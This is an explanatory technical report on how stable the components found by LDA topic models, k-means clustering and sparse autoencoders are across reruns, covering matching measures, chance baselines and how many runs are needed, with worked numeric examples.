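# Do the components found by unsupervised methods recur? Topic models, clusterings and sparse autoencoders across seeds, samples and sizes

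## Three methods that extract components, and why a second run can differ

Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabelled data. A supervised method learns from examples with the right answer attached, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. An unsupervised method gets only the emails and returns a compact description of them. Descriptions of this kind are often lists, such as a hundred themes in a newspaper archive, a dozen groups of customers, or thirty thousand directions inside a neural network. In this report, a *component* is one entry on such a list, whichever method produced it. People usually look at a component, decide what it stands for and name it. The *concept* is what they take the component to stand for, so it comes from the reader rather than the method.

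The components a method finds depend on more than the data. Most of these methods start from random values, and the user also chooses which data to include and how many components to ask for. A *run* is one complete fit with all of those choices made. A component *recurs* if a matching component appears in another run, under a matching rule stated in advance. *Stability* is the degree to which a method's components recur across runs. Topic models, clustering and sparse autoencoders serve as the examples throughout.

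### Topic models

A topic model is a method for collections of text. The most familiar one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), takes its name from *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003), by Blei, Ng and Jordan. Its input is a count of how often each word occurs in each document, with word order thrown away, plus the number of topics, which the user fixes beforehand. A topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, high for some words and close to zero for most. LDA assumes that each document mixes several topics, and that each word in it arose in two steps: a draw of a topic from the document's mixture, then a draw of a word from that topic. The probability of a word in a document is therefore a sum over topics j:

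P(word) = Σ_j P(word | topic j) × P(topic j | document)

Fitting a topic model starts with the texts and infers the topics and mixtures that make them probable. The output is a list of topics and the proportions in which each document mixes them.

Steyvers and Griffiths work through a small example in *Probabilistic Topic Models*. They defined two topics. The first gives *money*, *loan* and *bank* a probability of one third each, and the second does the same for *river*, *stream* and *bank*. They generated 16 short documents by mixing the two topics, then tried to recover the topics from the documents alone with a procedure called Gibbs sampling. It starts by assigning every word in every document to topic 1 or topic 2 at random. Then it visits the words one at a time, removes the current word from the topic counts, and draws a new topic for it. The probability of drawing topic j is proportional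 to the share of topic j made up of this word, multiplied by the share of this document assigned to topic j. Small constants keep either share from being zero. After 64 iterations, the procedure had reconstructed the topics fairly well for so little data, with *money* at 0.32, *loan* at 0.29 and *bank* at 0.39 in the first topic, and *river* at 0.25, *stream* at 0.40 and *bank* at 0.35 in the second.

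Rieger, Koppers and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability*, point out that this procedure involves chance at two points, the random first assignment and every later redraw. Two runs on the same texts with the same settings will therefore differ to some extent. Steyvers and Griffiths fitted 100 topics twice to 37,651 passages from educational texts, changing only the random start. A large share of the topics came back with similar word lists. In the worst-matched pair, the first run's topic began with *money*, *gold*, *poor*, *found* and *rich*, and its closest available partner in the second run began with *money*, *pay*, *bank*, *income* and *interest*. Both are about money in some sense, so whether the first topic recurred depends on how similar two topics must be to count as a match. Researchers therefore need to choose a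 matching rule before they count recurring topics.

Blei and his co-authors call the components topics to help intuition, but state in a footnote that they make no "epistemological claims" about them beyond their use in representing word distributions. From 16,000 news agency articles they extracted 100 topics and named one of them "Education". The name fits most of that topic's top fifteen words, including *school*, *students* and *teachers*, but not *Haiti*, *Manigat* or *Namphy*, the last two of which are surnames of men who led Haiti in the 1980s.

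### Clustering, and a rectangle with two answers

A clustering method sorts items into groups. The standard example is *k*-means, which takes in a set of points (each item described by numbers, so that distance between items makes sense) and a number of groups, K. It returns K centres and assigns each point to its nearest centre. The quantity it tries to make small is the total squared distance from the points to their centres:

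cost = Σ over points x of ‖x − nearest centre‖²

Arthur and Vassilvitskii describe the usual k-means procedure in *k-means++*. It starts with K data points chosen at random as centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, and then moves each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Neither step can increase the total squared distance from points to their centres, and there are only finitely many ways to group the points, so the procedure always stops.

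It might not stop at the best grouping, as an example with four points shows. The points are the corners of a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high, with A = (0, 0) and B = (0, 2) on the left and C = (4, 0) and D = (4, 2) on the right, and K = 2.

| Step | Start on A and C | Start on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| First assignment | {A, B} and {C, D} | {A, C} and {B, D} |
| Centres move to | (0, 1) and (4, 1) | (2, 0) and (2, 2) |
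| Second assignment | no change, stop | no change, stop |
| Final cost | 4 points × 1 = 4 | 4 points × 4 = 16 |

The first start ends with a left group and a right group. The second ends with a bottom group and a top group, and its total squared distance from corners to centres is four times as large. The procedure cannot improve on this second result, because each corner is already nearest to its own centre and each centre is already in the middle of its pair. A solution that the method's own steps cannot improve, although a better one exists, is a *local optimum*. The best solution overall is the global optimum.

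There are six ways to choose two of the four corners as starting centres. The two that pick both ends of a short side lead to the bad grouping and the other four lead to the good one, so a plain random start gives the bad grouping a third of the time. Arthur and Vassilvitskii's k-means++ reduces this risk by drawing each new centre with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. If A comes first, the weights are 4 for B, 16 for C and 20 for D, so the probability of drawing B, which gives the bad start, is 4 in 40.

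Plain random starts do worse on larger problems. Arthur and Vassilvitskii generated 10,000 points around 25 well-separated centres and ran k-means 20 times with plain random starts and 20 times with k-means++, using K = 25. The average k-means objective (lower is better) was 48,050 with plain random starts and 15.8 with k-means++. The best of the 20 plain runs still scored 25,735, so keeping the best of several runs would not have solved the problem. A random start almost always puts two centres into one true group and none into another, and the later steps never correct this. If the groups are equal in size, the chance that 25 random points land one in each group is roughly one in six billion.

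If the rectangle is a square, the left–right and top–bottom groupings have exactly the same cost. Choosing the start carefully will not favour either one, and we cannot choose between them by comparing costs, as we could when the sides were unequal.

### Sparse autoencoders

The third method extracts components from another neural network. When a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, the layer's *activations*. Single positions in that list are hard to interpret because each tends to be active in many unrelated contexts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild each list using only a few active units from a much larger set. Each learned unit is a *latent*, and the number of latents is the SAE's *width*.

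In the form that Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use, an activation vector x goes through two equations and one loss:

z = TopK(E x + e)  (encoder)

x̂ = D z + d  (decoder)

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Each row of the matrix E is the encoder vector of one latent, and E x + e gives every latent a score. TopK makes the latents sparse by keeping the k highest scores and setting the others to zero. Each column of D is the decoder vector of one latent, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The decoder vectors form the *dictionary*. The vectors e and d are constant offsets. An older design replaces TopK with the ReLU function, which sets negative scores to zero, and adds an L1 penalty, λ Σ |z_i|, to the loss. A larger λ pushes more latents to zero.

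Suppose x = (3, 4) and an SAE has three latents, k = 1 and no offsets, with the same encoder and decoder vectors: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The scores are 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps the 5, the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and the loss is zero. Without the third latent, the SAE would keep the 4 and return (0, 4), for a loss of 9. Training repeats this calculation over many activations and adjusts all the vectors to lower the loss. One SAE in Paulo and Belrose's experiments had 32,768 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. A second language model was then given text on which each latent was active and wrote a description as a guess at the concept, such as adverbs of frequency like "often" and "sometimes".

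An SAE starts from random weights and trains on a particular sample of text in a particular order. The order can matter because the SAE adjusts its weights batch by batch, whereas k-means in the form above uses all its points at every step, so order matters there only for ties. Paulo and Belrose held the text and its order fixed and changed only the starting weights. In their largest case, on Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents had a counterpart in the second SAE. They attribute the difference to the loss not being convex, which means it has many separate valleys and where training ends depends on where it begins. They suggest that the jumps TopK introduces may make this worse. Even so, the valleys could all have shared most of their latents, and Paulo and Belrose note that one could have expected more overlap than they found.

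### Another seed, another sample, another number

Software makes its random choices from a starting number, the *seed*. With the same seed, data and settings, a program will normally return the same list each time. That makes the run repeatable, and it is no evidence at all that a component recurs, since nothing was allowed to vary. (Writers on k-means also say "seeding" for the choice of starting centres, a narrower sense than the one used here.)

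"Does this component come back?" can mean three things, and the answers can differ for the same component.

If a component disappears when the seed changes but the data and the number of components stay the same, the fitting procedure can stop at more than one solution, as in the rectangle. Using the same seed for every run can also produce agreement that is mistaken for a finding. Paulo and Belrose mention a study that matched latents between SAEs trained on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. The Google DeepMind team told them privately that every SAE in that collection had started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the positive result probably depends on this.

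A second run can instead use a new sample from the same source, such as other articles from the same newspaper or other customers of the same shop. In *Clustering stability*, von Luxburg (2010) separates the effect of the sample from that of the seed by imagining a k-means that always finds the global optimum, whatever its starting point. Even then, if the data form four equal clusters at the corners of a square and K is 2, chance differences between samples decide whether the split is horizontal or vertical. A researcher who repeatedly ran a hundred seeds on one such sample and kept the result with the lowest k-means error would get the same split each time, while a colleague with a second sample could consistently get the other.

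The remaining option is to ask for more or fewer components. Some methods make this easy. Latent semantic analysis, an older technique for text, computes its dimensions in order of importance, so a solution with 50 dimensions is the first 50 of a solution with 100. LDA solutions aren't nested this way, as Steyvers and Griffiths explain, so changing the number of topics requires a new fit. Too few topics give very broad ones, and too many give topics that pick out odd word combinations. In von Luxburg's example with four clusters, K = 4 gives the same groups on every sample, while K = 5 splits one of the true clusters, and which one depends on the sample.

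A component can recur across seeds and samples but not when the number of components changes. Von Luxburg describes data with three clusters, two of them close together. With K = 2, the idealised k-means merges the close pair on nearly every sample of reasonable size. The merged group is stable even though K is wrong, and it splits in two at K = 3. Calling a component stable therefore tells us little unless we also know what was changed.

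### When a component has no name

A rerun is one of several ways to check a topic about schools. Someone can also read the documents that score high on it, or compare it with the newspaper's own section headings. An SAE latent with a description can be tested similarly, by giving a language model the description and asking it to pick out the passages that activate the latent. These other checks all rely on a concept that people already had.

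One reason to extract components is to learn something new about the data. *Microscope AI* is the idea of training a network on data and then interpreting the network for this purpose. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) presents it as a safety measure, because people would use what a predictive model has learned to make better decisions themselves, and so would not need to build a powerful system that decides for them. The paper quotes the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compares visualisations of a network to a telescope that makes the sky visible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes microscope AI as a scientific tool that most scientists cannot yet use, because recognising a significant new pattern takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself.

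Early demonstrations tend to use problems where the answer is already known. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks on nuclear data and extracted concepts that agreed surprisingly well with what physicists had worked out. That agreement is good evidence that the approach can find real structure, but the same check isn't available for a component that matches no known concept. Paulo and Belrose allow for such components in their definitions, counting two matched latents as a shared feature even if the feature "may not make sense to a human".

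An unnamed component cannot be compared with a heading, and no expert can say that it looks right. One can still test whether it predicts something or whether changing it alters the network's behaviour. One can also run the method again, which requires no understanding of the component. For microscope AI, the rerun has to include the network as well as the SAE. Kitouni and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on simple arithmetic arrived at different algorithms depending on their starting weights and settings. Chance therefore affects the result both when the network learns from the data and when the SAE learns from the network. Training ten SAEs on one network tests only the second effect, so a claim about the data, rather than about that one network, requires testing other networks too.

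## Setting up the reruns, matching components and allowing for chance

A rerun can change the seed, the sample or the number of components. For an SAE, it can also change the order of the training batches or the network that supplies the activations. Comparing runs requires matching their components, and even unrelated sets of components will show some agreement. The amount depends on the measure and the size of the problem, and in small problems it can be large enough to be mistaken for recurrence.

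### What to vary

Authors often write only that they used different seeds, which can describe quite different experiments. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) compared how three studies of SAE stability used seeds, and they also read the code for two of them. One study was by Paulo and Belrose. In another, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) called for researchers to report agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction error. In the third, Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal SAE, which keeps decoder vectors close to mixtures of real data points.

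| Study | Starting decoder vectors | Order of training batches |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | differ between runs | same in all runs |
| Song and colleagues | differ between runs | same in all runs |
| Fel and colleagues | same in all runs | differs between runs |

Fel and colleagues varied the encoder's starting weights but measured agreement on the decoder vectors, which were identical at the start, so their runs agreed perfectly before any training. Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, has a similar weakness because all its SAEs started from one seed.

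A simple precaution is to measure agreement between runs at step zero, when it should be no higher than chance. Brzozowski and Chung plot the distance between two dictionaries throughout training. For two ordinary TopK SAEs with different starting weights, the distance starts high and falls steadily. They call this *stabilisation*, and use *stability* for agreement at the end of training. Only convergence from different starts is evidence that the data made the runs agree, since runs that start out similar may never separate.

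In the code of Song and colleagues, the seed that differs between runs (42, 43 or 44) sets only the starting weights, which a reader could easily miss. The random state that draws the training batches is set once, before the first run, so all runs see the same activations in the same order. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, deliberately made the same choice so that any difference between their SAEs comes from the starting weights. A second laboratory would use its own batch order and probably its own text, so it would be likely to find less agreement than these studies did. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test changes in the training data, the domain or the underlying model. *Dataset sensitivity in feature matching*, a LessWrong post, compares the influence of the training dataset with that of the seed, the SAE type,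 the sparsity and the width.

Some methods have more than one trained stage, and rerunning them all together mixes their effects. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) applies an SAE to a model that uses hospital records to predict deaths. One stage learns the dictionary and another, the selector, picks out the latents that matter for each prediction. The study first retrained both stages with each seed, then retrained only the dictionary with five seeds, and finally kept one dictionary and retrained only the selector five times. With the dictionary fixed, the selector ranked the latents by importance in much the same order each time (a rank correlation of 0.87), so a disagreement between full reruns would mostly have to come from the dictionary.

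The network can be one of the stages too. *PhysSAE* (2026) trains several networks from different seeds to solve each differential equation, then trains three SAEs on each network. This nested design can separate disagreement between SAEs on one network from disagreement between networks.

### How many runs

Song and colleagues find that two or three runs are enough for a stable estimate of the mean agreement of one SAE configuration. The mean is taken over 16,384 latents, so chance variation in individual latents largely cancels out. The same runs give much less evidence about whether a particular latent recurs, because each further run adds only one yes-or-no result.

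Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on activations from GPT-2, took one as the anchor, and counted for each anchor latent how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. If each new run has the same probability p of containing a match, independently of the others, the count follows a binomial distribution. The count divided by 95 then estimates p, the latent's *recurrence rate*. They label a latent stable if its estimated rate is at least 95% (91 or more matches) and unstable if it is at most 5% (4 or fewer).

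Labelling a latent as always or never recurring requires many runs. A latent with recurrence rate p is absent from all of N further runs with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still plausible after no matches, 1 − 0.05^(1/N). By the same reasoning, the lowest plausible rate for a latent that recurred in every run is 0.05^(1/N).

| Further runs compared | No match in any: rate could be as high as | Match in all: rate could be as low as |
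|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 22% |
| 8 | 31% | 69% |
| 95 | 3% | 97% |

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, so each latent can be looked for in eight other runs. A latent missing from all eight could still turn up in nearly a third of all runs. With only two other runs, many latents that recur some of the time will seem to recur always or never. Out of 1,000 latents that each recur half the time, about 250 would be missing from both runs and another 250 would be present in both.

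Nine runs give 36 pairs, but these are not 36 independent measurements, because each run is in eight pairs and one unusual run lowers the scores of all eight. An error bar that ignores this will be too narrow. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* treats the pairs as dependent for this reason. Gerasimov and colleagues instead compare everything with a single anchor, and repeat the analysis with five different anchors to show how much the choice matters.

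The low run counts for SAEs are mostly due to the compute needed to train on billions of tokens. That reason doesn't apply to topic models, which are quick to fit. In *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs*, Mantyla, Claes and Farooq (2018) fitted LDA to 271,236 commit messages (programmers' notes on code changes) from the Firefox browser. One fit took less than two minutes on a laptop. They ran 20 fits and thought that this might be too few.

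### Matching topics and clusters

Components are numbered arbitrarily, so topic 7 in one run may correspond to topic 52 in another. Matching therefore starts with a measure of similarity between two components, and the natural measure depends on the type of component.

People usually interpret a topic by reading its ten or so most probable words. The simplest way to compare two such lists is the *Jaccard index*, the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two ten-word lists that share nine words score 9/11, or 0.82. The two money topics from Steyvers and Griffiths's reruns share only *money* among their first five words, so they score 1/9, or 0.11.

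The Jaccard index ignores order. Mantyla and colleagues considered Spearman's rank correlation as a remedy, giving any word that is missing from a list the lowest rank there. It behaves oddly on short lists. Two lists with the same ten words in reverse order score −1, while two lists with no word in common score −0.86, so the unrelated pair comes out as the more similar one. They recommend *rank-biased overlap* instead:

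RBO = (X_d / d) × p^d + ((1 − p) / p) × Σ (X_i / i) × p^i, summed over i = 1 to d

Here X_i is the number of words that the first i places of the two lists share, d is the length of the lists, and p controls how much the top places count. Mantyla and colleagues use d = 10 and p = 0.9. The measure adds up the overlap of the first words, the first two, the first three and so on, with declining weights. Identical lists score 1 and lists without a common word score 0. A list and its reverse score 0.51. Lists that differ in one word score 0.96 if that word is last and 0.73 if it is first, although their Jaccard index is 0.82 in both cases. The two money topics score 0.32 on their first five words.

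On the Firefox messages, Mantyla and colleagues found pairwise correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 among their four candidate measures (these three and one based on distances between clusters), so the choice made little difference there. Any measure that uses top words can give a lower score when a topic has hardly changed, for example when the tenth and eleventh words have almost the same probability and swap places.

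Another approach is to match all the runs at once. Mantyla and colleagues pooled the 400 topics from 20 runs of 20 topics, clustered them into 20 groups, and scored each group by how similar its topics were. The procedure did not require each group to take exactly one topic from each run. The least stable group contained 18 topics and another contained more than 20, so a group's size does not show how many runs produced the topic.

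Two clusters match if they contain the same items, so the Jaccard index works here too, with items in place of words. In the rectangle example, the left group {A, B} and the bottom group {A, C} share one corner out of three, which gives 0.33. That is also the lowest possible score for the better match when each clustering divides the items into two equal halves, because one of the two halves must contain at least half of the cluster. A score of 0.33 therefore means no agreement in that case, but with 50 small clusters it would mean considerable agreement. If the two runs used different samples, only the items in both samples can be compared.

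To compare whole clusterings, researchers often use the *Rand index*, the share of all pairs of items on which the two clusterings agree, either by putting both items in one cluster or by separating them. The four corners form six pairs. The left–right and top–bottom groupings agree on two of them, the diagonals, which both groupings separate, so the index is 0.33. Unrelated clusterings would agree on some pairs too. There are three ways to divide four corners into two pairs, and a grouping picked at random from these has an average Rand index of 0.56 with the left–right one. The *adjusted Rand index* subtracts this expected value and rescales, so that 0 means chance and 1 means identical:

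(0.33 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = −0.5

The two groupings agree less than expected by chance. The adjusted index gives one number for the whole clustering, so it can't show which cluster failed to recur. The Jaccard index of each cluster is more useful for that, provided one also calculates the value expected by chance.

### Matching latents

The usual way to compare two latents is by the *cosine similarity* of their decoder directions, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It doesn't depend on their lengths, which is reasonable, since doubling a decoder vector's length and halving the latent's activation leaves the contribution to the reconstruction unchanged.

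Suppose run A and run B each have three latents with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

*Best match* pairs each latent in A with the most similar latent in B. The scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, with a mean of 0.90, and at a threshold of 0.7 all three latents recur. *One-to-one matching* uses each latent in B only once and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity, which researchers find with the Hungarian algorithm. It pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. The mean is 0.73, and only two latents recur.

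The rules disagree about A2. It points in nearly the same direction as B1, so run A may have split between two latents what run B covers with one. If so, run B detects everything A2 does but has no separate latent for it. Starting best match from B instead gives scores of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.85, which lowers the mean to 0.73 and leaves B2 without a counterpart in A.

One-to-one matching also has a drawback, because a latent's match depends on the other latents in its run. If A1 has similarities of 0.95 and 0.60 to two latents in run B, and A2 has similarities of 0.90 and 0.10 to the same two, the highest total similarity comes from matching A1 to the second and A2 to the first. A1 then falls below a threshold of 0.7, although run B contains a latent almost identical to it.

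Large dictionaries seem to contain few such conflicts. Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one matching as the more principled rule, but the share of latents they count as recurring hardly changes when they use best match. Gerasimov and colleagues found a Jaccard index of 0.978 between the sets of latents matched under the two rules. Best match also takes much less computation. A single one-to-one comparison of Song and colleagues' largest dictionaries, which have 65,536 latents, took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

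Two averages recur in the literature. *Mean maximum cosine similarity* (MMCS) is the average score under best match, for dictionaries of F latents each:

MMCS = (1/F) Σ_i max_j cos(a_i, b_j)

Song and colleagues propose the *pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient* (PW-MCC), which uses one-to-one matching:

PW-MCC = (1/F) max over pairings π of Σ_i |cos(a_i, b_π(i))|

Song and colleagues' score uses the absolute value of each similarity, so a vector and its exact opposite count as a perfect match. This is hard to justify for latents that only take positive values, because one would add to the reconstruction what the other removes. If the dictionaries differ in width, the score averages over only as many pairs as the smaller one allows, so the surplus latents of the larger one don't lower it. Brzozowski and Chung instead report a distance, defined as one minus the mean one-to-one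 similarity without absolute values, so a distance of 0.2 is a mean similarity of 0.8.

Paulo and Belrose count individual latents and set a stricter condition. They match latents across runs twice, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. A latent recurs only if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. A latent's encoder and decoder vectors start out equal but can diverge during training. If a latent's decoder vector closely matches one in another run but the latent responds to different inputs, it would fail this test and pass the others.

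A mean similarity of 0.73 could come from a dictionary in which every latent returns somewhat altered, or from one in which two thirds return at 0.95 and the rest have partners at 0.30. Paulo and Belrose found that matched pairs do fall into two groups, one with high similarity and one with low. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports MMCS, the share of latents with a best match above 0.7, and the encoder-and-decoder count. It also excludes *dead* latents, those that have collapsed during training, by requiring a cosine above 0.1 between a latent's own encoder and decoder vectors. Whether dead latents are excluded can matter more than the matching rule. If 200 of 1,000 latents are dead and 480 of the others recur, the recurrence is 48% with the dead latents included and 60% without them. Brzozowski and Chung mention dead latents as a possible reason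 why Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than the older ReLU type while Song and colleagues found the opposite.

### How similar is similar enough

Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so they hardly point in the same direction. Paulo and Belrose chose this threshold after looking at their data. Pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average similarity of 0.72, and pairs on which they disagreed averaged 0.33. A threshold of 0.7 therefore excludes nearly all the pairs on which the matchings disagreed, but also a fair number of those on which they agreed.

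Psychologists have dealt with the same problem for much longer in factor analysis, which summarises the results of many tests by a few underlying factors, each with a list of loadings that link it to the tests. To compare factors from two samples, researchers use *Tucker's congruence coefficient*, the cosine similarity between their lists of loadings. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* puts the proposed cut-offs between 0.80 and 0.95 and describes them as mostly rules of thumb. In one attempt to set better cut-offs, practitioners judged how similar pairs of factors looked. Values from 0.85 to 0.94 corresponded to fair similarity, and two factors could count as equal only above 0.95.

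By these standards, two latents with a cosine of 0.7 are different latents. The squared cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, which is 49% at 0.7 and 90% at 0.95. The standards may not transfer directly to latents, however. Factor loadings are short lists of numbers that are often mostly positive, so even unrelated factors can have high cosines, while unrelated directions in 768 dimensions have cosines close to zero. In a large network, a cosine of 0.7 is therefore good evidence against coincidence, but much weaker evidence that the two latents stand for the same concept.

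Song and colleagues provide some evidence on the second point. They had a language model describe each latent in two matched SAEs, then had a model rate the similarity of each pair of descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs between 0.58 and 1 averaged 8.3, so some threshold above 0.58 looks sensible. But the top group includes 83% of all pairs, and the model rated only 20 pairs from each group, so we can't tell from these figures whether 0.7 is a better threshold than 0.9. Paulo and Belrose give an example of a pair with a cosine of 0.75 in which both latents respond to percent signs, but they picked it because both descriptions had scored well.

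Reporting results at several thresholds seems better than choosing one. *PhysSAE* gives the share of matched latents above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several types of SAE and found that a stricter threshold lowered the stable share for every type but did not change their ranking. Comparisons between SAE types therefore seem fairly robust to the choice of threshold, but a single percentage means little unless its threshold is also reported.

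A significance test isn't enough to establish that two components match. *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* notes that the tests developed for factors often give a significant result for congruence values below 0.80, even when the factors are known to differ. A significant result means that the similarity is unlikely to be due to chance, but two different concepts can easily be more similar than chance would produce.

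### What unrelated directions score

The *chance baseline* is the agreement that a measure gives when there is no shared structure to find. For directions, the simplest version compares two dictionaries of random vectors. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√d, or about 0.036 for d = 768. Best match takes the largest of F such values, though, and the largest of many draws is well above the typical one. For large F and d it is roughly

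√(2 ln F / d)

For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions this gives 0.16. The approximation fails badly in low dimensions because it uses a bell curve, which has no upper limit, while a cosine can't exceed 1. The exact value is easy to calculate, and the table shows both, using absolute cosines for the exact version.

| Latents F | Dimensions d | √(2 ln F / d) | Median best match, exact | Unrelated latents that pass 0.7 |
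|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.16 | 0.15 | practically none |
| 512 | 64 | 0.44 | 0.39 | practically none |
| 16 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.68 | about 44% |

The last row describes a real experiment. Song and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data built from 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, so that they could compare what an SAE learned with the truth. TopK SAEs scored 0.97, far above what unrelated directions would give, and standard SAEs scored 0.63. Unrelated directions would score 0.68 with best match and somewhat less with one-to-one matching. The standard SAEs may therefore have recovered little or nothing, although 0.63 looks like partial success on a scale from 0 to 1.

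*PhysSAE* reports an average similarity of about 0.35 and interprets it as a sign that different seeds find different but equally valid decompositions. That similarity would be more than twice the chance level with 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, but two random dictionaries would reach it with 512 latents in 64 dimensions.

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives the random baseline for MMCS from extreme value statistics, and it agrees with simulated random dictionaries to within 0.03% for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. In a small network with 128 dimensions, trained on arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value, which must therefore have been about 0.30. Such ratios are hard to compare across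 networks because MMCS cannot exceed 1, so the highest possible ratio depends on the random value and is only 3.3 here. Rescaling as in the adjusted Rand index avoids this problem and gives (0.73 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.61.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* finds the same gap between reconstruction and recurrence. With limited training, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between decoder vectors is still within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training raises the similarity, but agreement on when the latents are active and what they do in the network lags behind. The paper gives each score its own baseline, which is necessary because best match, one-to-one matching and counts above a threshold have different chance levels. The hospital study, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*,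 also uses a baseline specific to its measure. In that study, 77% of matched latent pairs shared at least two of their three main decoder variables, against 1.2% of random pairs.

Random vectors are a lenient baseline because real activations don't spread evenly over all available dimensions. Two SAEs that had learned only which dimensions the activations occupy would already beat it. If the activations lay mostly within 100 of the 768 dimensions, the typical best match between 16,384 unrelated latents would be about 0.4, compared with 0.15 under the standard baseline. Training procedures can also produce agreement. Liu reports that resampling, which restarts dead latents, raised MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, after which it fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to the training process rather than to anything the SAEs had learned, and comparing the SAEs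 with random vectors would not have revealed this.

A more demanding baseline repeats the whole procedure on something with no learned structure. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, keeping the architecture and SAE settings the same so that any agreement due to those would also appear on the random network. The share of stable latents collapsed, while the SAEs on the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable share over a wide range of thresholds. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly on the random network, so in this experiment measuring recurrence revealed a failure that the description scores did not. This baseline requires training a second set of SAEs, but it is the most convincing of those described here.

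### Activations with a large mean

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, and activations often lie some distance from it. For example, the points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

Brzozowski and Chung measured this effect in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They grouped the activations of its sixth layer with k-means and computed the cosine between every two centres. The average cosine was 0.362, and it fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation, about what one would expect from unrelated directions. In the vision model DinoV2, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001. They compare the uncentred case to a distant galaxy, whose stars all lie in almost the same direction from Earth however far apart they are.

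The problem affects any dictionary whose vectors stay close to the data mean, for instance because they start from k-means centres and never move far. Two such dictionaries will seem to agree even if they have nothing in common except the mean, and their agreement will look high compared with the random-direction baseline. Subtracting the mean before the k-means step, and starting the decoder's constant offset at the mean, removes the effect. Some researchers also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, but Brzozowski and Chung advise against this for language models because the individual coordinates of a network's activations have no special meaning. It can be hard to tell from a paper whether its scores need the correction. For example, Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their activations, which would have removed the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such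 step in the public notebook or the software library.

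## Topic models run again on the same texts

### Why a second run ends somewhere else

Gibbs sampling starts from a random state and redraws topic assignments at random. Separate runs often end with different topics, because chance groupings early in a run tend to reinforce themselves.

Suppose there are two topics of equal size and the sampler is redrawing the topic of one occurrence of *loan*. Topic 1 currently holds 60% of the other occurrences of *loan* and 60% of the other words in the document. The weights are 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for topic 1 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for topic 2, so the word goes to topic 1 with probability 69%. Once both shares have reached 90%, the probability is 99%. Topic 1's first small surplus arose by chance, as did the mix of other words in it. In one run *loan* may settle in a topic with *bank* and *interest*, and in another run in a topic with *house* and *rent*.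 To move from one arrangement to the other, the sampler would have to make many of these unlikely draws.

Statisticians call each of these arrangements a *mode*, a local peak in the probability of the topics given the texts. A sampler that ran forever would visit all the peaks and spend more time at the more probable ones, but actual runs are much too short for that. Rieger and colleagues used 270 passes through the texts and Mantyla and colleagues used 1,000, so each run probably stayed near one peak. *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data* (Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, 2016) introduced routines for checking how much this matters for a given collection of texts. A researcher fits the model from several starting points, takes one fit as the reference and compares the others with it.

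### A topic that returns and one that does not

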